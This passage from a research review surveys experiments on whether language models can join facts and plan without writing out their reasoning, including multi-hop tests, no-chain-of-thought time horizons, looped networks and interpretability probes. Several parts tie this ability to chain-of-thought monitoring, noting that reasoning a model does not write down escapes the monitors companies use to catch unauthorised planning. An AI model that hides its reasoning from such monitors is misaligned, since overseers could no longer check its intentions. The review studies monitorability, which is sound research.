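The models learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, all four models did no better than chance. The researchers could inspect the probabilities of two of the models, and both assigned the right city about the same probability as a random city from another question.

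One possible cause is the order in which a network stores facts. In a single forward pass, the model must find Hay before it can look up where Hay was born. If the birthplace is stored in earlier layers than the marriage, the model finds Hay too late to look up the birthplace. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama to store marriages in its lower layers and birthplaces in higher ones, but it still failed. Order alone was an unlikely explanation, because about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance. Rewarding the model for representing Hay internally did not help either.

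Putting the two facts in the same training document or in the prompt did help. But the same-document result may not show that the model joined the facts. When "Russ" and "Showing" appear close together, a model can learn to predict one from the other, which is the kind of shortcut that SOCRATES is designed to remove. Accuracy fell back to chance when facts about ten other couples were mixed into the document.

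The clearest success came when only one of the facts was invented. For example, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the invented fact that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that language. No text on the web mentions this person, so the model could not have learned a direct link between her and Scala's creator. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it correctly answered about 20% of the questions that required joining two facts without writing out intermediate steps, well above chance. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts but only about 65% of the real ones, so when it could recall both, it joined them at most about 31% of the time.

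Invented facts rule out contamination, and researchers can make new ones for every test. But a model learns them in a short burst of fine-tuning rather than from many mentions across a huge body of text, so a failure to join them may come from how it learned them. Balesni and colleagues give this warning, although they point out that some known quirks of memory appear in both kinds of training.

### Writing the whole training text

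Karmim and colleagues avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on text they generated. The text gives each of 100,000 invented people a birthday, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. Each person also has one friend and one enemy, who link that person's facts to other people's. The researchers split the people into two groups of 50,000, with no friendships or enmities across groups. The training text contained statements that joined facts about people in the exposed group, but only single facts about people in the held-out group.

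Models pretrained without any joined statements got 97% of the single facts and 1% of the two-hop questions right for the held-out group. The researchers then tried nine formats for the additional training text, some using ordinary sentences and others using labelled lists of items and relations. Some formats named the bridge, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", and others left it out, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". After pretraining, the researchers trained the models to answer questions about three quarters of the exposed group and tested them on everyone else.

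| Joined statements in the training text | Two-hop accuracy, exposed people | Two-hop accuracy, held-out people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the bridge | 8% | 1% |
| Sentences that leave out the bridge | 62% | 1% |
| Lists that leave out the bridge | 79% | 1% |
| Sentences and lists, with and without the bridge | 83% | 1% |

None of the nine formats raised accuracy for held-out people above 2%. Some formats made the models worse at answering questions about single facts about those people, but this does not explain the failure, because the models never answered a joined question about them correctly even when they answered both parts correctly.

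Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can join facts without written steps only if its pretraining data included joined statements. But much of their 83% success with exposed people, those who appeared in such statements, could be recall. For example, the sentence "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" already answers the question "Where was Marcus Halloway's friend born?" The models had not been trained on that question, but their pretraining data contained the answer.

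Two other results support this reading. Sentences that name the bridge contain the same information but did not help, perhaps because they do not match the form of the question. Accuracy on three-hop questions, whose answers the text never stated, stayed at or below 15% even for exposed people. The researchers suspect that the models learned associations for particular people rather than a reusable way of joining facts. The 83% figure also reflects lenient scoring, which counts an answer as correct if its first token is right.

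In less artificial text, placing related documents next to each other can help. Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, trained models on Wikipedia articles, one at a time or in small groups chosen from the articles listed for the same question. For the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, grouping raised accuracy on one set of multi-hop questions from 57% to as much as 69%, and on another from 62% to 79%. Models remembered the articles less accurately when the groups were too large.

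These models wrote out the articles they remembered before answering, so the experiment did not test reasoning without written steps. They also became better at choosing which articles to recall, which accounts for at least some of the gain. The result still matters for tests that filter by document, because a model can benefit when two facts appear in the same training sequence, even if they are in separate documents.

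### A general skill or a familiar bridge?

If joining facts were a general skill, a model that could do it for some people should be able to do it for anyone whose facts it knows. The results for the held-out people in Karmim and colleagues' experiment are evidence against this. But Llama could sometimes connect Nadia Hassan-Virtanen to the creator of Scala, even though no one had written about her either.

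The two results are compatible if the model needs earlier exposure to the bridge. Scala was already familiar from pretraining, which probably included many sentences about people who use it and the person who created it. But a held-out person's friend, who serves as the bridge, was also held out, so neither of them had appeared in a joined statement. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the person or the friend needed that exposure. The table compares the main results for questions without written steps. The SOCRATES percentages count only questions whose parts the model could answer, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

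| Test | Bridge | Had the bridge appeared in joined statements? | Joined questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karmim and colleagues, held-out people | Invented friend or enemy | No | 1–2% |
| Balesni and colleagues, two invented facts | Invented spouse | No | Chance level |
| Balesni and colleagues, one invented fact | Real thing, such as Scala | Very probably | About 20% |
| Yang and colleagues, best models | Country | Very probably | 83–85% |
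| Yang and colleagues, best models | Year | Probably | 6–7% |

Years do not fit the pattern well, since they are among the most common items in text. One reason may be that a single year is linked to very many facts. Yang and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that joining is harder for relations of this sort, but the proof covers only one-layer transformers. Another possible reason is that text often mentions years without using them to connect a person to an event. For example, "the capital of the country where she was born" is a more natural phrase than "the chemist who won the Nobel Prize in the year she was born".

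The explanation based on familiar bridges is therefore plausible but unproven. A better test would train the model on some joined facts about an invented person and ask it about different ones. For example, the training text could say where Marcus Halloway's friend was born, and the test could ask where that friend went to university. A correct answer would mean the model had learned from the training text to use the friend as a bridge, while a wrong answer would mean it had learned only the answers in that text.

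The outcome would matter for cross-field composition because statements rarely join facts from distant fields, almost by definition. If a model can only use bridges it has often seen in such statements, it will be weakest at making links that nobody has made before, at least when it doesn't write out its steps.

### Do the findings apply to current models?

Most of the controlled experiments used models far smaller than today's. Karmim and colleagues trained models with between 124 million and 774 million parameters. They argue that size would not change the result, and cite the persistent gap that Press and colleagues found in models of up to 175 billion parameters. That argument is weak now that Khandelwal and Pavlick have found smaller gaps in larger and newer models. Karmim and colleagues also argue that no number of parameters can replace missing training text. This leaves open whether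 ordinary text, which often mentions related facts together, provides enough practice for a model to learn a general method. They acknowledge that they cannot answer this with their artificial text.

Model size alone does not explain the failures. GPT-4o scored 84.5% on the country questions in SOCRATES but did no better than chance on pairs of invented facts. Since both scores came from the same model, the difference must come from the facts or from how the model learned them. In a separate test on real facts, Balesni and colleagues compared 19 leading models with and without written steps. The gap in scores seemed to narrow as models grew, but many models still scored zero in most question categories without written steps. The researchers had not removed questions whose first and last items appeared in the same documents, so the models may have recalled some of the correct answers. Ryan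 Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has since built a data set of natural facts to test newer models.

If OLMo 7B and Llama 3 8B can sometimes join two facts that never appeared together in their training data, then nothing in the basic design of a transformer prevents it, and there is little reason to expect a much larger model of the same type to lack the ability. A small model's complete failure is much weaker evidence about a large model, which has more layers and was trained on far more varied text.

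Writing out steps helps even more than model size does, and current models normally do it when they plan. It puts the hidden bridge into words that the model can read back. Most of the failures above then disappear, including GPT-4o's failure with years. In 96% of the SOCRATES questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet still got wrong with written steps, it had written down the wrong bridge. Those questions specify which bridge to look for, such as a person's birth year, while the request to get a violin to Oslo does not.

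## How many facts can a model join without writing the steps down?

When a model writes out its steps, it turns one hard question into several easy look-ups. A correct answer shows that the model knew the facts and chose the right ones to look up, but the network never had to carry a result from one fact to the next internally. To measure how much joining happens inside the network, researchers use no-chain-of-thought (no-CoT) tests, in which the model must answer immediately.

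A no-CoT score may be relevant to planning even though current models normally write when they plan, because a model has to retrieve a fact before it can write it down. In the violin example, the word "permit" will appear in the chain of thought only if the network has already connected the instrument with wildlife law. A network that can join more facts without writing the steps down may also find more distant connections of this kind, but this is a guess, because the questions in no-CoT tests state the connections.

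Many of the researchers also study unwritten reasoning because AI companies read chains of thought to catch models planning something unauthorised, and the companies cannot monitor reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

### Chains of natural facts

In January 2026 Ryan Greenblatt published results for a set of questions about facts that models already know from pretraining. Each question starts with a fact that is a whole number, such as the atomic number of an element, the age at which a famous person died, or the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives. A template then uses the number to look something up. One two-hop question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Other templates ask which state was the *n*th to join the union, or who won a certain prize in the year 1900 + *n*. Asking for the state's motto or the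 prizewinner's birthday adds a third hop, and if the answer is another number, it can be used for a fourth.

These questions join facts from fields that are rarely combined, such as chemistry and the history of the Academy Awards. But the link between the facts is an arbitrary number, and that link is stated in the question.

Greenblatt guarded against lucky guesses by choosing templates with so many possible answers and bridges that always guessing the most common answer or bridge would be right less than 5% of the time. Greenblatt also avoided phrases that a model can resolve immediately. For example, texts pair "17th US president" with Andrew Johnson so often that a question about the 17th president's birthday is really a one-hop question.

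GPT-4, released in 2023, correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. Newer models were not always better, since Opus 4 beat its successor, Opus 4.5.

Many of these questions resemble the SOCRATES questions that use a year as the bridge, which the best models of 2024 almost always got wrong. The scores are not directly comparable, because SOCRATES counts only questions whose parts the model knows, while Greenblatt reports plain accuracy, so a missing fact counts as a failure. On better-known facts, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%.

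The Gemini scores have an extra source of uncertainty. Google does not let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt began the model's answer for it and marked a reply wrong if it came back with reasoning. If the model sometimes reasoned without the service reporting it, the scores are too high. The unusual set-up could also have made them too low.

### Facts side by side and facts in sequence

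The number of facts in a question matters less than how many of them depend on an earlier answer. Greenblatt showed this with questions that ask for the sum of two numerical facts, such as an element's atomic number plus the age at which someone died. The model can recall both facts at the same time and then add them. Gemini 3 Pro got 89% of these sums right and Opus 4.5 got 86%.

Another set asked for the name of the element whose atomic number equals such a sum. The only added step is a look-up in the periodic table, but it cannot start until the addition is finished. Gemini scored 36% and Opus 4.5 scored 7%. The two sets used slightly different facts, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a drop.

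Models also did better at adding longer lists of facts than at following chains with the same number of hops, although the advantage was smaller than Greenblatt had expected. This suggests that, in planning, a step that depends on several facts at once may be easier to see in a single forward pass than one at the end of a chain, such as the violin's application date.

Recalling each fact from memory is also part of the difficulty. Greenblatt tested Opus 4.5 with a table of all possible inputs and outputs for each hop, so the model only had to match strings of text. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones.

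### Counting to 300 before answering

Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 scored best when Greenblatt added filler tokens after the question. Filler tokens have no useful content, and Greenblatt used the numbers from 1 to 300.

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

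A list of numbers can help a model recall who won an Oscar because a transformer does a separate computation at every token, and each computation can draw on the ones before it. The 300 extra tokens allow 300 more of these computations before the answer. Repeating the question several times has a similar effect.

A chain of thought feeds the result of one pass into the next, as when the model writes "1984" in the Olympics question. The numbers from 1 to 300 are the same for every question, so writing them as filler passes on no results. Filler lets the network do more computation in parallel, but the number of layers still limits how many steps it can perform in sequence. The gains from filler therefore suggest that a network without it often fails because it has too little parallel computation, even when it has enough layers for the chain.

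### From Einstein's birthplace to an element

In September 2026 Rohan Subramani compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 hand-written prompts. Most were multi-hop questions, and Subramani instructed the models to give the final answer in their first token. Subramani ran every prompt at least 20 times on each model, collecting 540 answers per model, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any of them.

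The longest chain has six hops. The model has to find the city where Albert Einstein was born, the longest river that flows through that city, the national capital farthest downstream on that river, the inventor that the capital's airport is named after, the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and the element with that atomic number. Subramani withheld the answers to keep them out of training data.

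Shorter versions of the question name one of the bridges, so the model can start further along the chain.

| What the question names | Hops left | Astra | Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| The city | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The river | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The capital | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |

Einstein's birthplace is probably the best-known fact in the chain, yet having to recall it cut Astra's accuracy from 62% to 20%. So longer chains seem to be harder in themselves, apart from how obscure the facts are. The difference between 62% and 70% is small enough to be due to chance.

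Astra may have scored 20% without ever completing the whole chain. Most surnames have four to nine letters, which leaves about six plausible elements, so a blind guess would be right roughly one time in six. Subramani's question, unlike Greenblatt's templates, doesn't guard against this. Astra's score rises as the chain gets shorter, which is better evidence of joining, because a model that always made the same lucky guess would do equally well on all four versions.

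Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. On a question that goes from a Japanese drink to a grain to the first name of a physicist, Astra was right every time and Sol was never right. Both models failed every attempt at a puzzle that required working out a cipher from an example. Subramani puts Astra's limit at about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol.

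The test is informal, as Subramani says. Running one question 50 times gives a good estimate of how often a model gets that question right, but not of how it would do on other six-hop questions. Subramani chose to publish the Einstein chain and a few other prompts in detail because they were instructive, so they may not be typical. The test did not check each fact separately, so Sol may have failed partly because it did not know who the airport is named after. A model may also skip some of the hops, for example if it associates the river directly with the capital. Subramani first suspected that Astra had seen the questions in training, but using newly written questions made this unlikely.

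### Measuring silent reasoning in minutes

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues measured what models can do without chain of thought (no-CoT) on a wider range of tasks than multi-hop questions. Their 43 benchmarks cover maths, coding, general knowledge, tool use and tasks related to AI safety. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), and used prompts and output restrictions to stop the models from reasoning in writing.

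Their measure is the no-CoT time horizon. It is the time a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time without written reasoning. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* log *t*))

Here *P*(*t*) is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*. Longer tasks are usually harder, so *b* is negative. The horizon is the time at which *P*(*t*) is 50%, which is e^(−*a*/*b*).

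Without chain of thought, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes. Across all the models, this horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. Over two years, that range allows anything from a doubling to a 20-fold increase. With chain of thought, the equivalent horizon for software tasks has doubled about every 182 days. The two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the progress since then has come from reasoning that models write out.

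The human times are less reliable than the curve suggests. Ward and colleagues had measured times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others, but used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5's 3-minute horizon runs from under a minute to about an hour. As a check, they replaced human time with the smallest number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve each question. By that measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, and horizons doubled every 437 days.

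Early results suggest that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 30 minutes. Researchers ran it on 37 of the benchmarks, and it scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5. There were too few long tasks to show where it would start to fail, so the estimate depends on how one deals with the missing tasks, as these results for short-answer benchmarks show.

| Benchmarks used | Astra's estimated horizon |
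|---|---|
| All the real ones | 2.5 hours, with no upper limit |
| The real ones, plus ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours on which Astra scores zero | 19 minutes |
| Only those where Astra's results varied from question to question | 9 minutes |

The researchers judged that the horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes and almost certainly between 8 minutes and an hour. That would be at least a fivefold increase on GPT-5.5 within the same year, far above the earlier trend. But the upper end of the range depends on the assumption that Astra would score zero on every longer benchmark, which has little support, so it is safer to conclude only that the horizon is more than 8 minutes.

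The ability also varies widely between tasks, which a single number doesn't show. Astra scored 77% on competition maths, compared with GPT-5.5's 39%, and counting to 500 first added another 12 points. On chained look-ups, Astra scored 100% with up to ten hops, while GPT-5.5 scored 63% overall. The sudoku score rose only from 25% to 31%. Astra's horizon, measured on separate benchmarks, ranged from 15 seconds on one kind of number puzzle to more than 2 hours on spotting sabotage in a record of actions.

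Astra's result on the Einstein question doesn't fit a 30-minute horizon either. Subramani estimates that a person who knows the facts would need less than 2 minutes, but Astra usually got it wrong. A time horizon is therefore a poor guide to how many facts a model can join. The two measures diverged because a long maths problem may need a lot of calculation that the network can do in parallel, whereas each hop depends on the result of the previous one.

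### Looped networks

One possible cause of Astra's improvement is a change in its network design. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) describes reports that OpenAI built part of Astra as a looped transformer, also called recurrent depth. An ordinary transformer sends each token through its layers once, while a looped one repeats some of those layers before it produces any output. If a 60-layer network runs 30 of its layers twice, it performs 90 layers of computation in sequence but stores the connections for only 60.

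This could help especially with multi-hop questions. In Balesni and colleagues' example, the network may identify Russ's spouse, Hay, only after it has passed the early layers that store birthplaces. A loop sends it back through those layers once it has identified Hay. Writing "Hay" would do the same, but a written token carries only a word or part of a word, while a loop passes on the network's whole internal state. Subramani favours this explanation, even though looping had apparently at most doubled the number of steps the network can perform in sequence.

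OpenAI disagrees. Its researchers said they had limited the looping so that people could still follow the model's reasoning. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected chains of thought to become harder to monitor, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". OpenAI attributed Astra's silent reasoning to its greater general intelligence. Subramani objects that this doesn't explain the ability, because something specific in the network must allow it to retrieve more facts in a row.

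A later OpenAI study is more precise. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports with a team of colleagues that no-CoT reasoning improves as the perplexity of the base model falls. A base model is a model after pretraining and before any further training. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *p*ᵢ)

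Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always split its probability evenly among ten tokens would have a perplexity of 10. On this account, better pretraining improves silent reasoning whatever the architecture. In the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathered further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and silent reasoning, and called on all the leading companies to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

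The two explanations are compatible. Pachocki and the OpenAI team also found that some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning, and draganover argues that looping can add to the effect of lower perplexity. Comparing Astra with Sol cannot show how much looping and lower perplexity each contribute, because the models belong to different generations and probably differ in much more than looping. A cleaner test would train a looped and an ordinary network to the same perplexity and give both the same multi-hop questions.

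### Why 8 billion parameters were barely enough

In controlled experiments, smaller models have been much less impressive at joining facts silently. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of good-quality web text. Sixteen were transformers, and the rest were linear models, which compress what they have read into a fixed-size memory and do not look back over all of it.

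The two-hop test needed no stored knowledge. The prompt gave three people's birth years and then introduced three more people, each born in the same year as someone in the first group. For example, the prompt might include "Ann was born in 1987" and "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and the model had to complete "Bob was born in the year of". Random guessing among the three years would score 33.3%.

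Almost every model stayed within 5 points of that. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%. A model could score 50% by solving only a quarter of the questions and guessing the rest at random. Most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated text into the prompt. All the models could repeat a birth year stated directly in a short prompt with at least 99% accuracy, so the extra hop caused the failures. Other wordings and other kinds of facts gave similar results.

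By contrast, Opus 4.5 chained three look-ups perfectly when it had the tables in its prompt. These models were far smaller. They were base models with no further training, and they saw no worked examples of the task. Size alone does not determine whether a model can join facts in its prompt, because Balesni and colleagues got fine-tuned models to join two invented ones, and one of those models also had 8 billion parameters.

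The training data may matter more. In earlier experiments, Allen-Zhu trained transformers with fewer than 100 million parameters on artificial text rich in multi-hop examples. With a small addition to each layer that mixes information between neighbouring tokens, a transformer quickly became almost perfect at the task. A very small network can therefore learn to chain look-ups, but models seem to learn the skill slowly from ordinary web text. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple reasoning examples from early in pretraining. If OpenAI did something similar for Astra, Astra's training data would be a third possible cause of the improvement, alongside looping and lower perplexity.

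The same experiments also show that a model can be better at predicting text without being better at using the facts in its prompt. At 8 billion parameters, every linear model predicted Wikipedia text better (had lower perplexity) than the standard transformer, but was worse at finding a stated birth year when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. The correlation that OpenAI found may still hold among models of similar design.

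## Can looking inside a model show that it joined facts or planned ahead?

The tests described so far rely on the choice of questions to guard against shortcuts. Researchers can also look inside the network to check whether the bridge appears in its calculations, and they can change the bridge to see whether the answer changes.

### Reading and changing the hidden state

For each token in its text, a model keeps a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which every layer updates. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score for every token it could write next. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the hidden state from a middle layer, showing which tokens would score highest if the network stopped there. Suppose a question asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. If "Texas" scores high in the middle layers and "Austin" overtakes it in later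 ones, the model seems to have used Texas as an intermediate step.

The logit lens detects only single tokens, and only information in the form the model uses for its output. In a newer method, Patchscopes, researchers copy a hidden state into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe it in words. They can also train a probe, a small program that uses hidden states to predict something, such as a later word.

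A network can contain information that doesn't affect what it writes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its later numbers, but the task requires no planning. To show that a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and check whether the output changes. In activation patching, they copy a hidden state from the model's run on one text into its run on another. In steering, they add the pattern of numbers associated with a concept to a hidden state, or subtract it.

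### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) read and changed the internal state of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024. Single units in a network tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable substitute for part of the network. It has 30 million features, which are patterns that are each active on few inputs and often match something a person can name, such as Texas. The researchers then traced how the features affected one another.

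In the question about Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to favour "Austin". The researchers found this pathway in the substitute model, so they checked it on the real model by suppressing the Dallas features. This weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals.

In the most convincing test, the researchers left "Dallas" in the question but replaced the model's Texas features with California features, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which a remembered link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced. The swap also worked with some places that are not US states, although the researchers had to apply those features more strongly. They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin that was active at the same time as the path through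 Texas, so a model can use recall and composition together on a single question.

Another example from the study comes closer to joining separate fields. The model had to predict the year, 1995, in a list of scientific references that cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Some of the active features represented the journal's founding date. Another, which the model also uses in ordinary sums, was for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 (here 36 and 1959). When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998.

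Nothing in the reference list mentions addition, so the model brought in arithmetic without a cue. But reference lists are common in training text, so the model had probably practised this combination many times. Lindsey and colleagues do not establish how it recognised that it needed to add. A planner told only to "get this violin to Oslo" must also recognise what knowledge it needs without a cue, but with far less practice.

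These examples show that the mechanisms exist, but not that they are typical. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present cases where it worked.

### Correct answers with no visible bridge

Khandelwal and Pavlick studied many more questions and found that models often answer correctly with no sign of the bridge. They applied the logit lens to the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 12 tasks, using only cases in which the model answered both the separate parts and the joined question correctly. When the task was to give the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite usually appeared in the hidden states before the Spanish word did. The director almost never appeared when the task was to give the birth year of a film's director. In 82% of cases, the signal for the bridge was either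 strong or close to zero.

The best predictor of which route the model took was the way it represents the first and last items. For some tasks, adding one fixed list of numbers to the embedding of any input gives roughly the right output:

*u*(*g*(*f*(*x*))) ≈ *e*(*x*) + *v*

Here *f* and *g* are the two hops, *e*(*x*) is the embedding of the input, *u* is the list of numbers that the model uses to score a possible answer, and *v* is the same for every question in the task. The better this formula fitted a task, the weaker the signal for the bridge. The fit accounted for 65% of the variation in that signal between tasks (*r*² = 0.65), and results were similar in four other models. When researchers used Patchscopes instead of the logit lens, the figure fell to 30%, so the strength of the relationship depends on how they read the hidden states.

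Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model goes through the bridge when it has not learned a good direct route in training. If they are right, a model should rely on the bridge more for cross-field questions, because text seldom links the first and last items. They did not test this, or whether the route through the bridge works better for new combinations, although they expect it does.

A bridge that seems to be missing may also be present in a form that the logit lens cannot read. As a check, the researchers copied hidden states from one question to another, similar to swapping Texas for California. The effect was clearest in the tasks with opposites and translations, where the bridge is usually visible. Even there, copying the states was much better at removing the original answer than at producing the answer that matched the new bridge. The evidence that the model uses the bridge is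 therefore weaker here than in the Dallas example.

### The layer-order problem

A model may find the bridge only after it has passed the layers that store the next fact, as in the example of Russ and Hay. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) identified this problem in *Hopping Too Late*, using questions such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", where the bridge is John Lennon.

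The researchers tested six open models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they removed questions that it could still answer when part of the chain was missing, as in "the spouse of Imagine". They then used Patchscopes to find the layer where the bridge and the answer each became readable. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, on questions that the model got right, the bridge first became readable around layer 8 and the answer around layer 17.

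They also took questions that a model answered incorrectly even though it could recall both facts, copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one, and resumed the computation from there. This method, called back-patching, gives the model another pass through the early layers, much as looping does. It corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and on which token they changed.

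Those percentages are generous because the researchers counted a success if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs to try, so some of the corrections may be luck, and nobody knows in advance which pair will work. The timing evidence is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge appeared around layer 12 on failed questions and layer 9 on successful ones, but in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier on the failures. The bridge was readable in 41% to 78% of failures, about as often as in successes, so many failures probably happen after the model has found it.

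Changing the network itself gives the idea more support. Pan and colleagues describe back attention, which lets lower layers reuse information from higher ones. It substantially improved accuracy on multi-hop questions, without the need to pick the best layers for each question afterwards. However, Balesni and colleagues trained Llama to store invented facts in the right order and found that this does not always prevent the failure.

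*Layer-Order Inversion* challenges the assumption that models work through the hops in order. If they did, the first bridge should become readable before the answer. The researchers looked at questions where Llama 3 8B got the whole question and all its parts right, and where both the first bridge and the answer were readable. Surprisingly often, the answer became readable before the first bridge.

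| Hops | Questions | Answer readable before the first bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37% |
| 3 | 185 | 46% |
| 4 | 116 | 70% |

The researchers propose that early layers retrieve many related facts at once, including possible answers, and later layers select among them. If so, back-patching works by strengthening a weak early memory of the answer, rather than by letting the model retry the lookup of Lennon's spouse.

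This evidence has weaknesses too. Patchscopes gives noisy readings in early layers, where common names such as countries can turn up by chance. On four-hop questions, the answer appeared an average of 1.4 layers before the first bridge, but only 0.2 layers before it when the researchers kept only the readings most closely related to the question. In GPT-J-6B, the only other model they tested, the answer to four-hop questions appeared after the first bridge on average. A shortcut would also produce an early answer. The researchers selected questions by whether the model answered them and their parts correctly, which does not rule shortcuts out.

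They tested whether the early signals matter, by corrupting hidden states at different places in the question. In Llama 3 8B, corrupting the states at the end of the question, where the early answer appears, did much less damage than corrupting the states for the person or thing the chain starts from. The stronger model may therefore make little use of the answer it recalls early. The study gives good reason to doubt that models always complete one hop before starting the next, but it does not overturn the result from the Dallas example, where changing the bridge changed the answer.

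### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Planning also requires choosing early steps to suit a later one, as when the violinist must apply in February because of a concert in March. Writing rhyming verse is a very small example of this. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

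When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model tended to end on "habit" and chose different words to lead up to it. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. The rest of the line usually changed to fit. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model had not planned the others or because their features did not capture the planning.

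*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of evidence into a general test with two criteria. Future-Token Encoding requires a feature that represents a word the model has not yet written. The logit lens must rank that word among its top results for the feature. Precursor Influence requires the feature to affect the tokens leading up to that word. To test this, researchers subtract *αw* from the hidden state, where *w* is the feature's pattern and *α* sets the strength, and let the model continue generating. The next token and at least one token between it and the later word must change, and the later word must disappear.

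A feature that meets both criteria counts as planning. If it represents the later word but has an effect only immediately before that word, the model is improvising. The researchers set aside unclear cases, such as those where the later word was already in the prompt or the change produced nonsense.

Google's small model Gemma-2-2B improvised on the carrot poem. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both criteria. On short programming problems it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, and could switch between the two from one token to the next. In one problem, the program had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each. Just before the model wrote a comma after the list's name, a feature for "1" was active. The program later needed that number to pick out the second item. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead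 of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

This is planning in a narrow sense, because the model prepares for a single digit a few tokens ahead. The model may have been following a remembered line of code and preparing for its next part, since sorting pairs by their second item is a routine task in Python. The two criteria distinguish planning from improvising, but they don't show whether the model composed the plan or recalled it.

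### Bigger models, mixed results

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In one test, the model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when it was needed. Suppressing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped 4- and 8-billion-parameter models that had chosen the wrong article.

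The same models did much less planning in verse. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line could change the rhyme in the second, and did so about 40% of the time in the larger models. But the words before the new rhyme did not lead up to it any better than the original words had. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to pick a future word before they learn to choose earlier words that lead up to it.

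*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. The researchers replaced that hidden state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B followed the new rhyme, in 63% of its completions at the most effective layer. The others took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, even though it was also available at the line break. Llama 3.1 70B was one of them, so size alone does not explain the difference. The test used only five pairs of first lines.

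| Model | Where a change alters the rhyme | Do earlier words prepare for it? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
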